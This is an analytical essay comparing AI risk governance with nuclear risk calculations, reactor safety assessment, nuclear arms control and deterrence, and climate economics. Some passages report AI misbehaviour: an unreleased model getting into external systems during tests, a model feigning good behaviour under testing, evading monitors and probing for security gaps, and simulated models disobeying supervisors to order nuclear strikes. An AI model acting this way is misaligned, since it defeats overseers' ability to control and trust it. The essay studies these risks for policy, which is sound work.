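The comparison is a little unfair, because LA-602 only had to set an upper limit on the danger, while Bravo's designers needed an accurate prediction, which is harder. But exaggerating the listed reactions doesn't protect against a missing one. LA-602 also omitted a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s, as Wiescher and Langanke note. By luck, the reaction had no bearing on ignition.

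### A "Compton constant" for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to make this kind of calculation. In a 2025 paper with three students, he defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He argued that it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it", and that if several of them agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

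It is reasonable to demand a calculation before acting, but the work has to start early. Teller asked his question three years before the first test, and AI developers may not have three years at the decisive moment. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) rejects plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on the nuclear case, reports Ord's argument that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

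The main objection is that nobody has a theory of misaligned AI that could support such a calculation, as nuclear physics did in 1942. Bethe knew how strongly nuclei repel each other and that energy is conserved. He lacked one measurable quantity, the rate of fusion, and LA-602 could use a deliberately pessimistic value in its place. No known law relates an AI model's training to the aims it acquires, or sets an upper limit on what a misaligned system could do. A researcher can still calculate a 90% chance of catastrophe, but the figure depends on assumptions that, unlike the fusion rate, can't be checked with an accelerator. Two companies could in good faith arrive at 1% and 90%, with no agreed way to tell which was closer.

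In terms of Bartha's test, the AI case lacks the feature that made the physicists' answer trustworthy. This weakens the argument for the proposed number more than the argument for caution. If Compton did set a limit, he expected the builders to show that the risk was below it, and a company that can't calculate the risk hasn't shown that.

Even an accurate estimate of a risk doesn't settle who may accept that risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and the two family members in the back. The calculation may be correct, but any sane passenger would still refuse. The physicist Percy Bridgman objected similarly in 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, that the case for running even the slightest risk of such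 a catastrophe was very weak.

### How reactor engineers estimate accidents

Reactor engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale and have more evidence to work with. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks a rare disaster into a chain of more common failures whose frequencies they can measure or at least estimate. An event tree starts with one mishap and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works.

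Take a reactor that loses its outside power supply once in 20 years (the numbers here are only illustrative). It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, so both fail one time in 2,500 if the failures are independent. Without generators, the staff fail to restore power in time to save the core in one case out of five. The frequency of core damage along this branch is

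1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/5 = 1 in 250,000 per year.

Now suppose that one power loss in 100 comes from a flood that also disables both generators. The probability of that branch is 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/5, or one in 10,000 per year, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A failure of this kind destroyed three reactor cores at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup power.

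The first full assessment, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators later adopted limits or targets for the chance of core damage, commonly one in 10,000 per reactor per year for existing plants. The target in international guidance for new plants is one in 100,000.

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each just met the target of one in 10,000 a year, the expected number of core-damage events would be 440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 a year, or about one every 23 years. Reactors have so far run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three well-known accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl, and Fukushima.

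| Source of the rate | Core damage per reactor-year | Average gap with 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 American study | 1 in 20,000 | 45 years |
| Common regulatory target | 1 in 10,000 | 23 years |
| Record, counting 3 accidents | 1 in 6,700 | 15 years |
| Record, counting 5 damaged cores | 1 in 4,000 | 9 years |

The observed rate is thus about one and a half to two and a half times the target, and three to five times the 1975 estimate. With so few events, chance could explain part of the gap. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The comparison is also rough because the 1975 study examined only two American plants, and the world's reactors vary in design and age. Counting partial meltdowns in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the observed rate.

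This is a respectable result for a method that adds up the chances of rare events. The industry could also check it, because cases of core damage can be counted and usually fall far short of a global catastrophe. Engineers revised their estimates after each accident. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve and the operators' misreading of it destroyed much of the core, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

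### Attempts to carry the method to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues try to build the equivalent of these trees. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, trace paths from each to harm in society, and assign every path a band of likelihood and severity. They must also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, which makes disagreements easier to find. But the likelihoods are mostly judgements, whereas a reactor engineer would often have test records for pumps and valves.

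Other researchers want a limit for AI similar to the one on core damage in reactors. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies state the maximum allowed probability of a harm of a given size. They advised using such limits mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, because direct estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on.

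AI companies have so far set thresholds for action without setting limits on the risk that may remain. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The framework's general rule gives no figure for "sufficiently"; an internal group advises and the company's leaders decide. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes this gap as general. It reports, after a long literature review, that the numbers developers commit to in advance specify how capable a model must be to force action, but hardly ever how good the safeguards must then be.

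The reactor industry's figure of one in 10,000 per year would be too high a limit for the chance of an AI developer causing human extinction. The world can tolerate a damaged reactor core every couple of decades because people survive to fix the next reactor. If ten AI developers each kept their chance of causing extinction to one in 10,000 per year, together they would run about a 1% risk per decade. In Jones's baseline, a risk of that size justified spending 15.8% of GDP a year.

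A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model will cause no serious harm outside the laboratory. Supporting claims could be that the model lacks dangerous skills, that its sealed computing environment will contain it, and that staff would notice and halt an escape attempt.

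OpenAI moved towards this approach in 2026, after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. In response, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in August and began rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier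 AI risk*.

Safety cases can fail in mature industries too. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company writing a safety case for its own model, with a release date approaching, is similarly tempted to assume that the model is safe.

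AI developers also face more unknowns than Bravo's designers did. Those designers overlooked one reaction among a limited set that physicists could in principle have checked one by one. There is no such set for the ways a model might go wrong, and OpenAI attributes the difficulty to the new complexity that appears at each level of capability. Developers also can't reliably estimate frequencies from past failures. They can count small incidents, such as escapes from test environments, but each new model differs from those that produced the record, and nobody will ever have a failure rate for permanent loss of control.

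A misaligned model could also work against its safeguards, which a reactor can't do. A flood can disable two generators at once, but not deliberately. A model that understood its situation might behave well in tests, avoid whatever its monitors look for and search its computing environment for security gaps. Three safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would together fail one time in a million if their failures were independent. If a model could defeat all three with the same deception, the combined failure rate could be close to one in 100. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. Security teams test defences in the same way, but they seldom quote a yearly failure rate because it depends on the attacker's skill.

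## Nuclear arms: rivalry, deterrence and international control

Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are more concerned with hostile governments than with faulty machines. These governments might race to build AI, threaten each other over it and fail to agree on limits. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by subject: the first years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival states, international treaties and agencies, and domestic safety rules.

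Hatz finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons useful despite the differences between them, which critics usually say are too great for lessons to carry over. Theories of deterrence and arms control give people terms for stating exactly how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and learning that a successful one could not work for AI is also useful. Radical proposals from the 1940s make equally radical ones for AI easier to discuss.

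She is right that nuclear weapons can provide a vocabulary for discussing AI without closely resembling it, but a warning does require a close resemblance. The failure of a plan in 1946 is evidence about AI only if the cause of that failure is present again, which is Bartha's condition. A proposal can also become easier to discuss without becoming more likely to work. The review can't show how many scholars find the comparison useful, because Hatz selected works that draw lessons from it.

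### Arms races

A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour arms in response, and both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it is the usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads.

According to Hatz, scholars tend not to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. One model in her review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the security dilemma with a patent race, in which the first to finish has the advantage and nobody is sure how far the others have got. In this model, competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Safety research can also increase the risk. If a government would refuse to deploy a system with a 10% chance of disaster but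 would accept 5%, research that halves the danger raises the actual risk from zero to 5%, because the government now deploys the system.

Once two nuclear states can destroy each other, more warheads add little advantage, and both have a reason to negotiate. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list this as one difference between nuclear weapons and AI, whose advantages they say don't level off. If they are right, a government has less reason to stop at any particular level of AI capability.

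### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once international controls were working. An American committee had proposed an international body that would control uranium and other raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls took effect, and the two sides never reached an agreement.

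Hatz reports two accounts of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that no rival will consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

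That cause could easily recur, since a freeze on AI development would suit whichever country was ahead. But in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was three years from its first test, whereas Wildeford and Delaney, two critics of AI deterrence, estimated that the United States and China were probably only months apart in 2025. A freeze would therefore preserve a smaller lead, which makes the precedent somewhat less discouraging. It is also a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn.

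### A treaty and an agency for AI

Baruch's plan failed, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has at least slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine states have them today. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, describes the treaty's bargain in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agree to work towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

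Several proposals adapt the bargain to AI. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit non-members' access to essential supplies.

In a bargain over AI, it would be hard to separate what a country gives up from what it receives. With nuclear technology, a country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero point out that peaceful and harmful AI can't be separated in this way, since a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A country that gave up the most capable models would also lose many of their benefits. Panda thinks a bargain for AI similar to the nuclear one will be hard to find.

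The treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. Altman and Hassabis have both pointed to the agency as a model for governing AI (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025). According to Hatz's review, critics of the proposal note that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software changes faster than institutions do, and that governments don't agree on the danger of AI the way they agreed on the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima.

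Verification may be the hardest part of nuclear arms control to copy for AI. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this case to show that arms inspectors depend on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. No accepted measurement reveals whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level nuclear treaties have handled, if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

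Fujimoto and Benz still use nuclear arms control as their main reference because it offers the longest record of verifiable agreements between hostile superpowers. But arms control has weakened, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. That month, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. They doubted that anyone could build a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system, and several preferred to begin with small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular talks between experts.

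Some nuclear precedents for cooperation require no treaty. The United States shared the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. A government gains when its rival's weapons are harder to set off by mistake, and Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could share AI safety technology for the same reason. Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, cautions from the nuclear cases that sharing more complex technology requires each side to reveal more, which takes more trust.

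### Is compute like enriched uranium?

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs many advanced chips. These materials and chips are physical and hard to make. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Governments could therefore try to limit who builds dangerous AI by controlling chips, as they limit who builds bombs by controlling nuclear material.

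The first problem is deciding how much is dangerous. For plutonium, the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Physics determines this figure, so it changes little. Suppose a treaty capped AI training runs at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure California uses to define a frontier model. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a developer could reach the same ability with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The negotiators would have to lower their cap 27-fold to keep restricting the same ability. Panda adds that data, training methods and a model's design also matter.

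Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls.

The analogy with nuclear material fails more seriously once a model has been trained. Stolen plutonium is missing from its owner's stock and makes only a limited number of bombs, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original and then make any number of further copies. Sastry and colleagues, among the main advocates of controlling compute, accept that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They borrow only the general idea of controlling a scarce physical input. Controlling chips can still help somewhat after a leak, because running many copies of a large model takes many chips, but it does little against a small model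 that runs on ordinary computers.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs as follows:

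1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could invent new weapons far faster than anyone else, and might even be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would be in danger, too, if the state lost control of its system.
3. AI projects are easy to damage. They need huge data centres that are difficult to put underground, their supply chains are fragile, and most companies have lax security.
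4. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, starting with covert interference and moving up to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.
5. Each state, expecting others to wreck any bid for dominance, would refrain from making one.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

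| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Main cost to the offender | Its cities | Its AI project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Both populations | Both countries' AI projects |
| How rivals detect the act | Radar, satellites and the explosions | Spying or inspections |

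Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they object to critics who judge it by the standards of retaliation.

The difference affects how reliable the threat must be. To use invented numbers, if an attacker gains 100 from a successful nuclear attack but loses 1,000 if the target retaliates, attacking loses on average whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 11, so even doubtful retaliation deters. If superintelligence is also worth 100, but having a project sabotaged means losing only 10, racing loses on average only when the chance of successful sabotage is above 10 in 11.

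Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the problem is worse, because a state that halts its own AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage adds no further loss, even a tiny chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would also have to pay to protect its project, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. Such measures would give the state more to lose by racing, but they would threaten something beyond the AI project, which brings back the danger of war.

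**A clear threshold.** Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists this clarity among the reasons that nuclear deterrence works. Hendrycks proposes that the threshold for AI be thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, answers that this is about as late as anyone could react. Automation also increases in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war.

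Hendrycks and Khoja think most forecasts leave months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no enemy has shut down the American power grid. The example doesn't quite fit AI research, where a rival might not know that anyone had crossed the line. Everybody would notice if the grid went down, so the only uncertainty is about the response.

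**Visible progress.** Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments could miss a real advance, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without their proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. MIRI finds this argument circular if states have to threaten sabotage to get inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own research, has recognised an acceleration only in hindsight, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better.

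**Credible sabotage.** Sabotage may only delay an AI project, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can restart from an earlier one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the small sample of war games that MIRI's author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider even a delay useful because it gives states time to negotiate.

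Developers can also improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But defences against sabotage often also help prevent the theft of model weights, which chip controls can't remedy.

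Other strategists draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Submarines that could survive a first strike made the nuclear rivalry more stable, because neither side could win by attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance as well as resilience. Nuclear history includes both the submarines and the attacks on Iran, so it can't settle whether AI projects should be easy or hard to sabotage.

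MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a stable arrangement. MIRI accepts the description but would set the threshold for intervention much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a time. MIRI also asks why nobody had observed states going beyond export controls to stop each other's projects if the incentives were already so strong.

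### Four objections to the comparison

AI Frontiers objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so countries could restrict nuclear technology without disrupting most of their economies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), compares AI to industrialisation instead. Industrialisation produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, without putting every factory under state control. This is a good argument against treating all AI as a weapon, but a weaker one against special rules for the few largest training runs, because most businesses would never notice such rules.

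Private companies also build most AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first bombs, cost less than $50 billion, while recent investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A government that isn't the main builder can't manage the danger through central secrecy, but it can still regulate the builders, as it does in nuclear power.

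A third objection is that countries can't keep others from acquiring advanced AI. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Chinese firms may eventually match the leading chip-makers, and AI models only slightly behind the best are often free to download. Chip controls would then delay the spread of advanced AI without stopping it, though the delay may still be worthwhile if it is used for safety work.

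The last objection is that AI becomes more useful gradually, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could instead spread through armies and economies as electricity did.

These objections are stronger against today's models than against superintelligence. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Patel accepts that overwhelmingly powerful AI should not stay in private hands if only one company could build it, but he expects many competitors, each about a year behind the best. The main dispute is therefore whether a lead of a few months could become permanent. Anthropic now considers its threshold for dramatic acceleration met, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

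### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, then at Stanford University, argue in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to a sudden nuclear attack. They say the comparison with a sudden attack relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger, which leaves out what scientists later learned about indirect effects. In a nuclear winter, damage spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. Their examples of such damage from AI are disinformation that sows distrust, social media that increases polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democratic debate. They also fear that all-or-nothing thinking, which drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race, will return with AI.

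The comparison with nuclear winter is useful because it shows that indirect harm can exceed direct harm. In models of nuclear war, hunger threatens far more people than the bombs kill, so nuclear winter is hardly a milder analogy than nuclear war.

The analogy is weakest on causation, because scientists can model each step from smoke to famine but nobody has traced a similar path from disinformation to mass death. Nuclear winter also begins with a sudden war, while the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe build up gradually. Their examples mostly involve people using AI badly, or platforms using it carelessly, so we can learn little from them about misaligned AI.

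### How the nuclear frame directs attention

In 2026 American officials and company heads used the nuclear comparison for different purposes. President Trump and the Department of Energy have repeatedly called the country's AI effort "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to the Angry Planet podcast episode *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*. Amodei wrote that he and others had expected AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. His company, Anthropic, has said that the most advanced systems may need to be regulated more like nuclear energy or finance than like software today.

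The comparison then became an argument against Anthropic. Early in the year, the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Gruber (2026) quotes his conclusion that, to the extent AI matches nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military. Patel replied that the government could have bought from one of Anthropic's competitors.

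The nuclear frame makes who controls the technology the main question, whether people use it to justify a national project, regulation or punishing a company. It also focuses attention on rivals and on a sudden, decisive use. A government that thinks this way will fear coming second, and may cut safety testing to avoid it. The United States could control the bombs it built in 1945, but the winner of a race to superintelligence might build a system it can't control, and would then be worse off than if nobody had finished. MAIM partly allows for this, since Hendrycks and Khoja count loss of control among the reasons for sabotage.

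Slogans about races and Manhattan Projects leave out the many accidents and errors in nuclear history. Panda attributes the Cuban missile crisis largely to misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and declined to report it as an attack.

Nuclear history has no precedent for a weapon that chooses its own targets against orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Xu and colleagues placed 12 language models, now outdated, in simulated crises. Some of the models disobeyed their supervisors and ordered nuclear strikes. Deterrence works by changing what a government decides to do, so it offers no protection against a strike the government has already forbidden.

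## Climate change: accumulating harm, extreme outcomes and scientific panels

Unlike nuclear deterrence, climate change involves no adversary. Drivers, farmers and power companies warm the planet as a by-product of their ordinary activities. Some people who compare AI with climate change have this kind of harm in mind. Others borrow an economic argument about unlikely but extreme outcomes, or the idea of a scientific panel that tells governments what researchers know.

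### Harm as a by-product

Economists use the term externality for a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue while the warming affects everyone, so the company burns more than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers who take risks with other people's lives. By Jones's figures, a 1% risk of death costs each American about $100,000, or roughly $34 trillion for the whole population. A founder who stands to gain a billion dollars by releasing a risky model early might accept their own $100,000 share of that cost, even though they would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. Competition makes this worse because a developer that waits takes the full loss from the delay but removes only its own share of the risk.

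An energy policy researcher writing in Resources in 2026 concluded that, without federal rules, AI companies have no incentive to slow down. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and any company may lose customers if its agents visibly misbehave. But customers can't respond to faults that are hidden from them, such as a model behaving well only when it is being watched.

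The standard remedy is to make polluters pay, through a tax or the courts. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that liability for corporate misconduct already justifies action against AI companies, whatever one thinks about extinction. Liability could work well for bounded harm, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. To discourage the worst risks, governments would have to charge for them in advance, as a carbon tax does, and they would need something measurable to base the charge on.

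Carbon dioxide suits a tax because a tonne of it has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. AI risk has no equivalent unit. Two developers using the same amount of compute may create very different risks, and a careless one using a tenth as much could contribute most of the danger. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from 2023, lists the lack of an objective measure as one of the main differences between AI and climate change. It also says that each tenth of a degree makes warming a little worse, with no natural threshold below which it is safe. Most harms from AI, such as spam and job losses, may grow in the same way (some writers think they could add up to an existential catastrophe). The essay makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is.

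Every country burns fossil fuels, but two countries produced most of the notable AI models in 2025. American institutions produced 59, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. An agreement on AI would therefore need far fewer parties than one on climate change. In this respect AI is closer to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987, only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

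However, those companies could sell substitutes. Innovation has also helped with carbon dioxide. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and many firms now choose clean power because it is cheaper. According to the 2023 essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to have a similar commercial advantage over unsafe AI.

Feedback is also faster for AI than for climate change. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries, so the emitters won't live to see most of the damage. AI developers can notice some failures within weeks, as OpenAI did before it paused a large training run in August 2026. Fast feedback helps companies repair the failures they can observe, but it would come too late if the failure were a permanent loss of control.

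### Weitzman's argument about extremes

Most estimates of climate damage concentrate on the amount of warming that scientists consider most probable. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this can miss most of the expected loss. The missing part is tail risk, the share of expected harm that comes from improbable but extreme outcomes. In simplified form, his argument runs:

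1. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and the evidence can't rule out a very strong response.
2. Having to estimate this uncertainty from limited data makes extremes more probable. On a bell curve whose spread is known, an outcome five standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If five observations are all there is to estimate the spread from, the probability is about one in 500.
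3. Probabilities in such a "fat" tail fall slowly as outcomes get worse, and the damage may grow faster than they fall.
4. The worst outcomes then contribute most of the expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the loss is 1 at 3 °C of warming and is multiplied by 20 with every further 3 °C. Both tails below give 6 °C a probability of 1%. Beyond that, the probability falls almost immediately to near zero in the thin tail, while in the fat tail it falls with the fourth power of the warming, so doubling the warming divides it by 16.

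| Warming | Loss | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 98.7% | 0.99 |
| 6 °C | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 9 °C | 400 | 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| 12 °C | 8,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.06% | 5.00 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | | 7.0 |

With the fat tail, an outcome with a 1-in-1,600 chance accounts for more than 70% of the expected loss. The two columns are nearly identical up to 6 °C, so observations of ordinary warming would hardly help anyone tell which is right.

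Another row for 15 °C would add 41 to the fat-tail total, and each row after that would add even more, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman called his general version of this result the "dismal theorem". It states that, under certain conditions, the expected loss has no upper limit and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that those conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters. But the theorem needs both a sufficiently fat tail and a loss that grows without limit. If losses in the example are capped at 8,000, the row for 15 °C adds only 2, later rows add less and less, and the total is finite. An unlimited loss would also justify giving up nearly everything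 to avert any threat with even a tiny chance of ending civilisation, including an asteroid strike, but people don't act that way.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. The basic idea survives Nordhaus's objection, because even with the loss capped at 8,000, the fat tail makes the expected loss several times larger than the thin tail does.

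### Does the argument work for AI?

In one way, Weitzman's argument applies better to AI than to climate change. He reasoned that less evidence about a risk means a fatter tail in the probability distribution of its outcomes. Climate scientists have temperature records, evidence from past climates and well-tested physics, while nobody has observed a permanent loss of control over AI.

Timing also strengthens the argument. Economists usually give future losses less weight. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a loss a century away counts for about 2% of its full value, while a loss ten years away counts for 68%, or 34 times as much. The researcher writing in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" partly because its worst risks may arrive within several years.

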